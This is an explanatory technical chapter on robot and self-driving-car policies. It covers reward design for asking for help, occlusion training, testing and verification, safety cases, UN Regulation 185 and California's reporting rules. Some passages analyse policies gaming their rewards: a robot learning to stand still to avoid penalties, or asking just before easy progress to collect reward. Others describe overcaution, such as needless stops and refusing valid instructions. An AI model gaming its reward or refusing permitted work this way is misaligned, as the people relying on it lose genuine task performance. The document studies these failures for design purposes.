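Other researchers reward the robot for looking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) give a flying robot extra reward for filling in a map of the space around it. The robot flew more safely than robots with fixed cameras. But according to Gökbakan and colleagues, who discuss the same experiments, the extra reward increased the area mapped without helping the robot reach its goal more often. Such a reward may still help early in training, when the robot seldom reaches its goal and has little other reward to learn from.

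#### Stopping to avoid penalties

A large penalty for accidents can teach a robot to stand still. With the rewards in *LEAP*, and ignoring delay, a robot that falls in one run in 20 and reaches the goal in the rest averages a reward of about 1.8 per run. If a fall cost 100 instead of 2.5, the same robot would average −3.1, so it would score higher by never moving. A robot that is still learning falls far more often, so it would learn to stand still long before it could walk well enough to score higher by walking.

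Starting the robot close to the goal helps, because even an untrained policy can succeed there. Engineers can also keep the penalty for falling low at first and raise it as the robot improves. Rewarding progress is not enough if the penalty is large. A driving policy also needs empty scenes in its training data, or it may learn to brake whether or not anyone is there, as ReCogDrive did.

### Putting a price on questions

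PACT, the household robot that remembers its user's answers, learns when to ask in a similar way. At each step the robot first guesses what the person wants and then decides whether to check. He and colleagues give it these rewards, where $c$ is the price of a question:

| | Its guess was right | Its guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the guess | 1 | −1 |
| Asks first | −c | 1 − c |

If the guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, acting earns 1 − 2*p* on average and asking earns *p* − *c*. The robot should therefore ask when

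$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the robot should ask when its guess is more than 40 percent likely to be wrong. If the penalty is 2 or more, it should never ask. Even with no penalty for asking, it should act on a guess that has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, because a question that confirms a right guess earns no credit in the table. That may be acceptable for deciding which mug to bring, but a wrong action that could hurt somebody needs a much larger penalty. Changing the penalty for a wrong action from −1 to −100, with the penalty for asking at 0.2, lowers the threshold for asking to about 1.2 percent.

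A different reward can teach the robot to ask constantly. If it received a reward of 1 for every correct action, with or without help, and no penalty for asking, it would have no reason to act on its own guess. A robot that stops asking early in training because of a penalty no longer learns how much the answers would help, so it may stay silent even after engineers lower the penalty. They can prevent this by making it occasionally ask at random during training.

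He and colleagues trained PACT with ten simulated people in five simulated homes, updating the policy at the end of each day. They compared it with language models that decided whether to ask from a written prompt alone. A model with two examples in its prompt asked most often and was accurate about tasks, but was weaker at working out the person's goal. Models prompted in two other ways asked few questions and often acted while still uncertain. The trained policy was accurate with fewer questions, often asking a lot at first and less as it learned about the person. A version trained with separate penalties for interrupting and for acting wrongly did about as well.

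The simulated people always gave the right answer, so the policy couldn't learn that answers can be wrong. Training also needs a record of whether each guess was right. A robot in a real home could get this by storing its guess before it asks and comparing that guess with the reply. When it doesn't ask, somebody has to tell the robot whether it helped.

PACT also has a daily limit on questions. The policy receives the number left as an input, so it can learn to save questions for later. When none are left, it has to act on its guess. For tasks where a wrong guess is dangerous, the robot should stop instead.

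Asking more questions doesn't always make an assistant more helpful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that calculates the value of each question, so it needs no training. It satisfied about 6 percentage points more of its users' preferences than one that always asked.

### Learning when to ask from recorded missions

A company may not want a robot to interrupt real operators while it learns. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a policy trained only on recordings, a method called *offline* reinforcement learning. The researchers cut 134 simulated tunnel missions into more than 99,000 overlapping sequences of 100 steps. The sequences serve as the policy's memory, so it can distinguish a robot that has just slowed down from one that has been stuck for a while. To vary the human help, the researchers modelled the advice of 27 real operators, with separate models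 for novices and experts.

At each step, the policy earns 1 if the robot explored new ground and loses 1 if it didn't. When it asks, the reward depends on what follows:

| After a request | Reward |
|---|---|
| A human helps and the robot explores new ground | Between 6 and 11, depending on how much |
| A human helps but the robot makes no progress | −1 |
| Nobody helps and the robot gets going by itself | −1 |
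| Nobody helps and the robot stays stuck | 1 |

These rewards strongly favour asking. A robot that is certain to make progress alone earns 1 for carrying on. If a human always responds, the robot earns more on average by asking, as long as the chance of progress afterwards is at least 29 percent. The robot also earns a reward for any progress after the human's advice, even progress it would have made anyway, so a policy could collect this reward by asking just before an easy stretch.

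The policy didn't ask for help constantly, and outdoors it asked less often than a fixed rule did. This may be because the training method lowers its estimates for actions that seldom appear in the recordings. Robots with simulated novice operators explored 217 square metres on average when training included predicting how much progress they would make with and without help, and 199 when it didn't.

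The simulated operators in these tests responded immediately. A robot trained with such operators gains nothing by asking early, while it still has time to wait for a reply. Engineers can add unanswered requests and realistic delays to the training data, including the long queues that follow a power cut.

### Training on simulated occlusions

Ordinary demonstrations seldom include enough blocked views for a robot to learn how to handle them, so researchers add more. In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built five simulated tasks for a robot with two working arms and a third that holds its only camera. A panel appears between the camera and the object the robot needs, and the robot has to move the camera to see past it.

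People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. They mostly moved the camera first, kept the working arms still, and then carried on. In every demonstration, the panel appeared at the start and moved at the same two stages of the task. The researchers then tested four policies without a panel, with the panel at the trained stages, and with it at random times:

| Policy | No panel | Trained stages | Random times |
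|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% |
| A-FAR (the paper's own) | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% |

All four did better with the panel at the trained stages than with a clear view, which suggests that they had partly learned a routine of starting, moving the camera and continuing. The random test was also harder because the panel could move up to six times instead of twice, so the timing alone may not explain the whole drop.

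A policy can follow such a routine by using the position of its own arms as a cue for when to move the camera. Luo and colleagues therefore hid the arm positions from A-FAR in some training examples, so that it had to rely more on the image. When the panel appeared at random times, the success rate rose from 19 to 23 percent, based on a single training run. Varying when the panel appears during demonstrations, and leaving it out of some, would address the problem more directly.

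When interruptions came at random times, π0.5 moved the camera well enough to uncover about as much of the hidden objects as A-FAR did, but it completed only a fifth as many tasks. No policy finished stacking blocks under these conditions. In tests on a real robot, a person played the panel's role and interruptions came at the stages used in training. A-FAR succeeded in 73 percent of these trials and the best alternative in 43 percent, with ten trials per task.

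*Learning to See While Learning to Act* (2026) reports a similar problem. A policy trained separately from the planner that chose its views succeeded in only 8 to 24 percent of trials, even from the correct final viewpoint. The paper attributes this to the policy's use of fixed coordinates, and its own system generates the view and the movement together in the camera's coordinates. Luo and colleagues found that switching A-FAR to camera coordinates instead lowered its success rate with a clear view from 52 to 29 percent. The two systems differ too much to show which coordinates are better, but in both cases a good view was not enough for the robot to succeed reliably.

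### Instructions that don't fit the scene

Most robot demonstrations pair an instruction with a scene in which the robot can carry it out, so a VLA has few chances to learn when not to start. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on 1,413 simulated tasks with faulty instructions. Each instruction contradicted itself, named an object that wasn't there, misstated a position or demanded something physically impossible. The paper derived each faulty instruction from an ordinary task and compared what the robot did with both versions.

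The models completed between 79 and 99 percent of the tasks with the ordinary instructions, and still completed the original task in 22.5 to 77.2 percent of runs with the faulty ones. Completing it can be reasonable, since a user who asks for the mug on the left when the only mug is on the right may want that mug. It is harder to defend when the instruction names an object that isn't in the scene, but the models still completed the original task in an average of 64 percent of those runs.

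A robot that fails a task hasn't necessarily stopped trying. Hou and colleagues looked at runs in which a model failed with the faulty instruction but succeeded with the ordinary one. On average, the arm still moved 59 to 74 percent as far towards the original object as it did with the ordinary instruction, depending on the model, and the size of its movements fell by only 13 to 37 percent. They call this *Failed Persistence*, meaning that the robot keeps trying and then drops or misses something. Counting these failures as refusals makes the robot seem safer than it is.

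Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. No model changed in the intended direction on all four measures of its movement. When told to check, π0-FAST completed 21 percentage points fewer of the original tasks if the instruction was faulty, but also 39 points fewer if nothing was wrong.

The models in these tests also had no standard way to refuse or ask, so they could have stopped only by holding the arm still. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a VLA to detect a false instruction and reply with a correction or a question before moving. Such training needs examples in which the robot should stop or ask, each paired with a nearly identical scene in which it should go ahead. Without the go-ahead scenes, the robot could learn to refuse whenever a scene resembles a refusal example.

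## Verifying the policy before release

A test that records only whether a robot finished its task can mistake a fumble for a refusal. Before releasing a policy, its developers need to show separately that it rarely proceeds when it shouldn't, that it doesn't stop or ask needlessly, and that it stays safe when human help is late or wrong. Four measures cover this:

- *Wrong-proceed rate*: of the encounters in which proceeding would be unsafe, the share in which the machine proceeds.
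- *Needless-stop rate*: of the encounters in which proceeding would be safe, the share in which it stops.
- *Help rate*: of all encounters, the share in which it asks a human.
- *Outcome after a wrong answer*: of the wrong answers it receives, the share that lead it to do something unsafe. Late and missing answers need the same count.

Suppose a car encounters cones beside its lane 1,000 times in testing, and the lane is open 950 times and closed 50 times.

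| Policy | Enters closed lanes | Stops at open lanes | Asks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceeds | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | Never | 95.0% |
| Cautious, never asks | 1 of 50 | 95 of 950 | Never | 90.4% |
| Asks, and every answer is right | 1 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 150 times | 98.0% |
| Asks, and four answers are wrong | 5 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 150 times | 97.6% |

The policy that drives into every closed lane gets a higher overall score than the cautious one because most lanes are open. In the last row, humans wrongly call four closed lanes open and the car acts on their answers. Its wrong-proceed rate rises from 2 to 10 percent, but its overall score falls by less than half a point.

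### The risk-coverage curve

Many policies proceed alone when their confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise stop or ask. *Coverage* is the share of encounters in which the machine proceeds alone, and *risk* is the share of those in which it was wrong to. For the same 1,000 encounters, a car might do this:

| Threshold | Proceeds alone | Enters a closed lane | Risk | Open lanes where it holds back |
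|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 351 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 154 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 15 | 1.7% | 65 |
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |

On a graph of risk against coverage, these points form a line that is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. If the confidence scores were useless, the line would be level at 5 percent. Rescaling the scores doesn't move the line, because it leaves the encounters in the same order.

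To choose a threshold, a designer should look at the encounters that each step adds. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 200 encounters, of which 3, or 1.5 percent, have a closed lane. Lowering it again to 0.80 adds 100 encounters, of which 11, or 11 percent, have a closed lane. If wrongly going is 50 times worse than wrongly waiting, the car should go only when the chance of a closure is below about 2 percent. The designer should therefore lower the threshold to 0.95 but not to 0.80, even though the average risk at 0.80 is only 1.7 percent.

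### Varying the scene and injecting faults

In a simulator, engineers can vary what blocks the view one step at a time. With 4 van lengths, 10 starting points for a child behind the van, 8 running speeds and 25 start times, they get 8,000 scenes. Each is worth running three times: with the child hidden, with the van transparent but still solid (as in the 2026 work on OnCue), and with no child. If the car hits the child only when the van is opaque, it has to approach more slowly or from a better angle. If it hits her in both versions, its prediction or braking is at fault. If it crawls past when nobody is there, it is needlessly cautious.

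These tests show what the software does in those scenes, in that simulator. If the car stops for a child running at 2 metres a second but hits one running at 2.5, engineers should test the speeds in between. The share of scenes the car passes doesn't measure its crash rate, because engineers didn't choose the scenes by how often they happen.

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. To test sensor faults, engineers can use the degraded driving data in Occluded nuScenes (2025). Faults matter most when they coincide with a hazard, as when a lens is dirty and a child is behind a van. A guide from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2023), recommends using scenarios to search for dangerous combinations of malfunctions and traffic hazards.

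Testing should also cover the answers people give when the machine asks for help. Pathak and Krishna's 2026 model of a robot asking for help includes a human who is wrong 5 percent of the time, but that average doesn't show what one wrong answer can do. Testers should give the machine false answers, late answers, no answer at all, and answers that were right ten seconds ago but no longer are. Tests of a driverless car should include the false "No" from Austin.

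### Checking every path through a model

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the exact probability that a policy will end in a bad state, whereas tests only sample the policy's behaviour. The engineer writes down a POMDP and a fixed policy with limited memory, and a program then does the calculation, counting every possible sequence of observations. PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs for this.

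The robot at the puddle is simple enough to check by hand. Its looks are right 90 percent of the time, and it keeps looking until clear results and alarms differ by two. Suppose there is a hole. Starting from a balance, the next two looks are both clear 1 percent of the time and both alarms 81 percent of the time. Otherwise there is one of each, and the robot is back where it started. It therefore drives into the hole with probability

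$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.81} \approx 0.012$$

The needless-stop rate is also 1.2 percent, by the same argument with the results swapped. Test runs could only estimate these figures, however many were done.

These error rates are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. If each look is right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, the wrong-proceed rate is 5.9 percent. If accuracy stays at 90 percent but a second look always repeats the first one's error, the rate is 10 percent. Engineers should therefore recalculate with worse numbers than they measured. A neural network is harder to check because its memory isn't limited to a short list of states. Engineers usually have to check a simpler approximation of the network, and the result applies only to that approximation.

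### Proofs about reachable positions

A reachability proof shows, without using probabilities, that the car can avoid a collision whatever the other road users do, within stated limits. Nyberg and colleagues' 2026 planner, which always keeps a checked way to stop, relies on such an argument. A proof for speeds up to 2.5 metres a second covers every speed in that range, including the speeds that tests at 2 and 2.5 would miss.

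The proof holds only within the limits it assumes. With the braking figures used earlier for a row of parked cars, a car 2.5 metres from the row can safely do 25 km/h if children run at up to 2.5 metres a second, but only about 6 km/h if a child on a scooter is moving at 4 metres a second. The proof also depends on the car detecting the child as soon as she is in view, reacting within half a second and braking at 7 m/s². All three can be checked on a test track, and it is much easier to measure how often a car takes longer than half a second to react than how often it hits children.

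### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can avoid having to verify a large neural network by pairing it with a simple backup controller, an arrangement often called a *Simplex architecture*. At every step, the network proposes a movement, and a monitor checks whether the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If it could, the machine makes the movement; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup controller and the mechanism that switches between the network and the backup.

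The separate safety filter that Nyberg and colleagues tested on a hill crest works roughly like this. Its late, hard braking illustrates how a monitor that switches late protects people in front of the car but increases the risk to those behind it.

A monitor also makes mistakes. Suppose a policy would make an unsafe move in 10 of 10,000 encounters, and the monitor catches 90 percent of unsafe moves and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other encounters. The monitor reduces the number of unsafe moves from ten to one but causes about 100 needless interventions. That may be acceptable in a warehouse but may not be on a freeway, where each intervention is sudden braking. And if the monitor uses the same camera network as the policy, it will fail to detect the same cones.

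### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses, a company therefore needs about 30,000 encounters with them without an illegal pass, and miles on an empty freeway don't count toward that total. With one failure it needs about 47,000 encounters, and with two about 63,000.

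Twenty test cars that each met one stopped bus per school day would reach 30,000 encounters in 1,500 school days, or more than eight years. A fleet of 3,000 cars would take ten school days, but only after release. A limit of one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters isn't especially strict, since the same fleet would still pass a bus illegally about every three school days.

The encounters must also be independent, so 30,000 variations on one recorded street don't count as 30,000 encounters. They must all involve the same version of the software, too. Koopman argues that if Waymo's school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, the company's earlier miles were driven by different software and didn't predict how the new version would behave.

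Retesting after each repair makes a car more likely to pass by chance. A car that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If engineers make ten repairs that don't change this failure rate and run the full test after each one, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one run has no failures. They should report every run, including those with failures.

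Fault injection can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed for rare causes of violations. Suppose the car asks an agent about 10 percent of the buses with active signals, and agents wrongly answer "no" for about 2 percent of those, so that false answers occur for 2 in 1,000 such buses. To keep violations from this cause below 1 in 10,000, the car may act on at most 5 percent of the false answers. By the same formula, 60 injected false answers without a violation are enough to show that it meets this limit, whereas waiting for 60 to occur naturally would take about 30,000 buses. This works only if the 10 and 2 percent figures are right and the injected errors resemble real ones. Agents probably make most of their mistakes on blurred or partly blocked images, so the tests should use those.

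### The safety case and two standards

No single method covers everything, so developers combine the results in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, developers might claim that the delivery car can pass parked vans safely, and argue that it always keeps enough room to stop for anybody running out at up to 2.5 metres a second. The evidence would be the reachability proof, track measurements of reaction time and braking, and observations of how fast children run. A reviewer can challenge each part, for example by asking whether a child on a scooter could go faster than 2.5 metres a second.

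ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They have to search for the unknown ones and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Khan and Vijay note in *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A remote agent who misreads an image arguably belongs in the same analysis.

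Testers can estimate how often a car will meet new kinds of situations, even though they can't list them in advance. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 10,000 blocked lanes included 20 kinds of blockage that appeared only once, the next one has about a 1 in 500 chance of being a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are, and it holds only if the car keeps driving in similar places.

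UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a company to make a safety case (an argument that its product is safe), have it assessed independently, and keep checking after release that its assumptions still hold. The standard sets no pass marks or test mileage. Because the company can't rule out surprises, it has to detect and respond to them. The safety case must also cover the people who contribute to safety. If a company relies on remote agents to prevent crashes, it needs evidence of how often they are wrong, how long they take to respond, and what the car does in the meantime.

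### The United Nations regulation

The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which come in two versions, also rely on a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including Japan and members of the European Union, while a parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can put into their own law.

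Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that it would take effect in "roughly one month."

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft template, as Sidley points out, has no numerical performance requirements, so it sets no maximum wrong-proceed rate. Needless stops fall under a requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. British guidance on that requirement still allows a car to wait at a turn or slow for a light. The guidance is listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes the UN's working papers.

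The fallback rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't. If that person fails to respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, as AUTOCRYPT explains. A driverless car must do so without any human backup. An early draft of the guidance suggested that driverless features could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction requiring both types to aim to stop in a safe location, within the traffic rules, after leaving their operational design domain.

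Manufacturers must also explain how they chose their test scenarios, including those in which the car has to start a fallback. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a requirement for "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions", including conditions at and beyond the edge of the design domain. However, the European Commission's revised guidance on fallback tests encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios but no longer refers to statistical methods, like 3/*n*, for choosing a sample size.

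Remote help is the largest gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the draft refers to remote support 19 times but defines only *remote termination*, which switches the driving system off from a distance. In October 2026, Britain suggested possible requirements for what a car must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group responsible also plans to consider stopping places that could contribute to a later collision, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Until then, a backlog like the one in San Francisco is left to each manufacturer's safety case. The European Union's 2022 regulation is more specific in one respect, as it bars a remote operator from driving a fully automated vehicle (DGITM, 2024).

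Countries are also setting their own rules. China published a mandatory standard on the same day as the UN notification, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). Under the standard, if a person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the car must aim to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may gain chapters on remote assistance, roadworks and safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

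### Guarantees that assume familiar conditions

Researchers disagree about how much a guarantee is worth if it holds only under conditions like those tested. The disagreement is clearest for conformal prediction. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that its guaranteed rate depends on having calibration examples from the same distribution as the situations the robot meets in use. Critics reply that a robot most needs protection in situations for which it has no such examples.

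The guarantee is weaker when some scenes are unfamiliar, but it still holds. If a method is right in 90 percent of familiar scenes, and 3 percent of all scenes are unfamiliar, it is right in at least 0.97 × 0.9, or 87 percent, of all scenes. That is useful for a robot choosing between mugs. But the method may be wrong in every unfamiliar scene, and those scenes may all involve the same few people, such as the crew of a roadworks site with an unusual layout.

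Tightening the guarantee through further calibration on familiar scenes helps less and less. Suppose 1 percent of scenes are unfamiliar and the machine gets half of those wrong. If it also gets 1 percent of familiar scenes wrong, familiar scenes account for about two-thirds of its errors. If engineers cut that error rate to 0.1 percent, familiar scenes account for only about a sixth of the remaining errors.

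One answer is to apply the guarantee only in familiar scenes and have a monitor stop the machine or hand control to a human in the others. But the monitor then has to work in conditions it wasn't calibrated for. Lee and Har set their alarm thresholds on ordinary successful runs, then tested with the objects moved. Their monitor's balanced accuracy was 90 percent in one set of these tasks and 61 percent in another. In the second set, the four other monitors they tried scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing. An engineer could not have told from the ordinary runs which result to expect.

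Guarantees based on physical limits usually carry over to new conditions better than ones based on frequencies. Children don't run faster on an unfamiliar street, and the car can assume longer braking distances when the road is wet. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to deciding how often a robot asks about bowls and mugs, and reachable sets to deciding how fast a car passes a van. But a reachability proof doesn't establish what a school bus's lights mean. For rules like that, Koopman recommends special validation work early in the design, which would at least show whether the system has trouble with them. He also wants federal road tests for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that passing such a test wouldn't prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road.

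## Judging the policy in service: disengagements, incidents and crashes

Tests before release cover only some of what a car will encounter, so somebody has to keep judging the policy once the car is on public roads. For years, California's main public measure was the *disengagement*, a switch out of autonomous mode during testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old legal definition. A disengagement happened when the technology detected its own failure or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, it meant deactivating the technology to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

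Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. It added that some of the companies filing them questioned their value.

### What the disengagement reports contain

Companies with a testing permit reported their disengagements every year. They didn't have to include disengagements from simulations, tests outside California, or driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The latest total was over 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), up from 4,498,066 the year before (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025).

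Driverless cars drove 12 percent of the test miles in the earlier year and nearly half in the later one. Nobody in a driverless car is ready to take the wheel, so a mile without a disengagement doesn't mean the same thing as it does in a car with a safety driver. The reports also leave out most of the driving by Waymo, which has the largest fleet. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, but its latest annual report covers only 3.3 million.

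The reports describe where each disengagement happened, under what conditions and why. To learn from the causes, an engineer would want to sort them into perception, prediction, planning and other. A short description often isn't enough for that, as these invented entries illustrate:

| Stated cause | Obvious class | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Car braked hard for a plastic bag | Perception: it mistook the bag for something solid | Planning: it recognised the bag and braked anyway |
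| Car did not give way to a turning cyclist | Prediction: it expected the cyclist to go straight on | Perception: it lost track of the cyclist |
| Car drove too close to cones | Planning: it left too little room | Perception: it did not detect the cones |
| Computer restarted | Other: hardware fault | Other: software fault |

A count of causes therefore depends heavily on how each company describes them.

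### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, gives these figures for the latest year:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

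Zoox's cars went about three times as far as Waymo's between disengagements. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that Zoox's cars drive better.

Companies' disengagement rates could differ solely because they test on different roads. Suppose a car disengages once every 5,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles on quiet roads. If a company drives 80 percent of its test miles in the centre, the car will average about 6,100 miles per disengagement. If the company drives only 20 percent there, the same car will average about 17,900.

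Different thresholds for taking over could also explain it. The Robot Report notes that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. Suppose two companies test identical cars, which get into 200 doubtful situations every million miles. The first company's drivers take over in 50 of them and the second's in 16, so the companies average 20,000 and 62,500 miles per disengagement. If one in 100 of the situations left to the car ends in a crash, the first company has 1.5 crashes per million miles and the second has about 1.8, despite its better disengagement figure.

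A company that wants to report few disengagements has a reason to tell its drivers to wait before taking over. A distracted driver also lowers the count. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was streaming television, would have produced very few disengagements before the crash. The DMV warns that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have become worse, or the company may have moved its tests to harder streets. With an average of 646 miles, about a third of the gaps between disengagements would be longer than 700 miles if disengagements happened at random. The average therefore does not support Consumer Watchdog's conclusion that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention.

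A driverless car's request for advice does not have to count as a disengagement, because the car stays in autonomous mode while it waits and when it acts on the answer. In Austin, a car that asked for advice received a wrong "No", which led it to pass a stopped school bus without leaving autonomous mode. Even if the company had been testing the car under a California permit, it could have reported no disengagement that morning.

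### The rules California adopted in April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California replaced the annual disengagement reports with several more specific ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to report system failures instead, to avoid overreporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The final rules are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. What a company must report depends on its permit:

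| Event | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System failure after which a person took over | Monthly | No | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilization | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

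If a police officer marks a notice as urgent, the company has 24 hours to pass it on. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Police could issue notices from 1 July, although the Assembly's paper gives the date as 1 January.

A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every one that makes a test driver take over, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. But a car can misread a scene even when every part works as designed. The definition includes degraded performance, so if a driver took over because the car was heading into a closed lane with high confidence, a cautious company might report it, while another might argue that nothing had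 malfunctioned.

The new form also has no separate categories for perception, prediction and planning. Its categories include software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. If one car fails to detect cones and another detects them but drives through them, both events could go under "software" or "construction", though the two faults need different repairs.

The braking reports are more informative. A company must report braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second if it slows the car by at least 3 m/s. It must also say what kind of object the car braked for, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. A high share of reports with that answer would suggest that the car often brakes for nothing or for things it can't identify. But the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out most streets where a child might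 run out from behind a van. It also doesn't apply to routine driving under a deployment permit, though a company applying for one must submit a year of braking data.

#### Safety cases, remote staff and emergencies

To get a permit, companies must now submit a safety case that addresses 14 areas, including how they test for unknown hazards. For remote assistance, it must give the conditions under which a car requests help, the response times, and the average and maximum delays on the link. According to Inside Global Tech, some commenters objected that these requirements go further than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection. The DMV will grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

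A company with ordinary cars must test them for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before deployment. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an incident show with 95% confidence that incidents happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. That is enough testing to catch a car that often gets stuck, but far too little to estimate the rate of rare injuries.

Remote assistants must have a driving licence and pass training for each type of request they handle. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV accepts foreign licences. The company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. That explanation would have been useful before the San Francisco blackout. The items listed for the safety case don't include how often assistants give wrong answers.

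In an emergency, officials can send a company a message marking an area to avoid. The company must direct its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid that area, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to be out. Companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the agency's new powers to limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations and driving in bad weather. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on other roads.

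### What the new reports can miss

An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to qualify. But the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of moving an immobilized car, so companies may interpret the definition differently.

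On a strict reading, at most 63 of the 1,593 long stops Waymo's cars made during the blackout would count as immobilizations, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest.

Applying the rules to a deployed robotaxi shows what else they would capture:

| What the car does | What the company has to report to the DMV |
|---|---|
| Waits five minutes in a lane for an answer, then drives on | Probably nothing |
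| Passes a stopped school bus after a wrong answer | Nothing, unless an officer issues a notice |
| Enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything | Nothing, unless an officer issues a notice |
| Brakes hard for a shadow | Nothing |
| Stops across a junction until firefighters move it | An immobilization |
| Hits a pedestrian | A collision |

The DMV can still demand details of any incident it hears about. But police notices depend on an officer seeing the violation, and according to the Assembly's paper, the notices carry no set penalty.

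### Crash rates and their human benchmarks

Crash rates avoid some of these problems because it is harder to exclude a crash by changing the definition. But judging safety from a crash count also requires the distance driven and another rate for comparison. Companies reported 927 crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. That number alone doesn't show whether the cars are safe, since it includes minor crashes and doesn't account for how far the cars drove.

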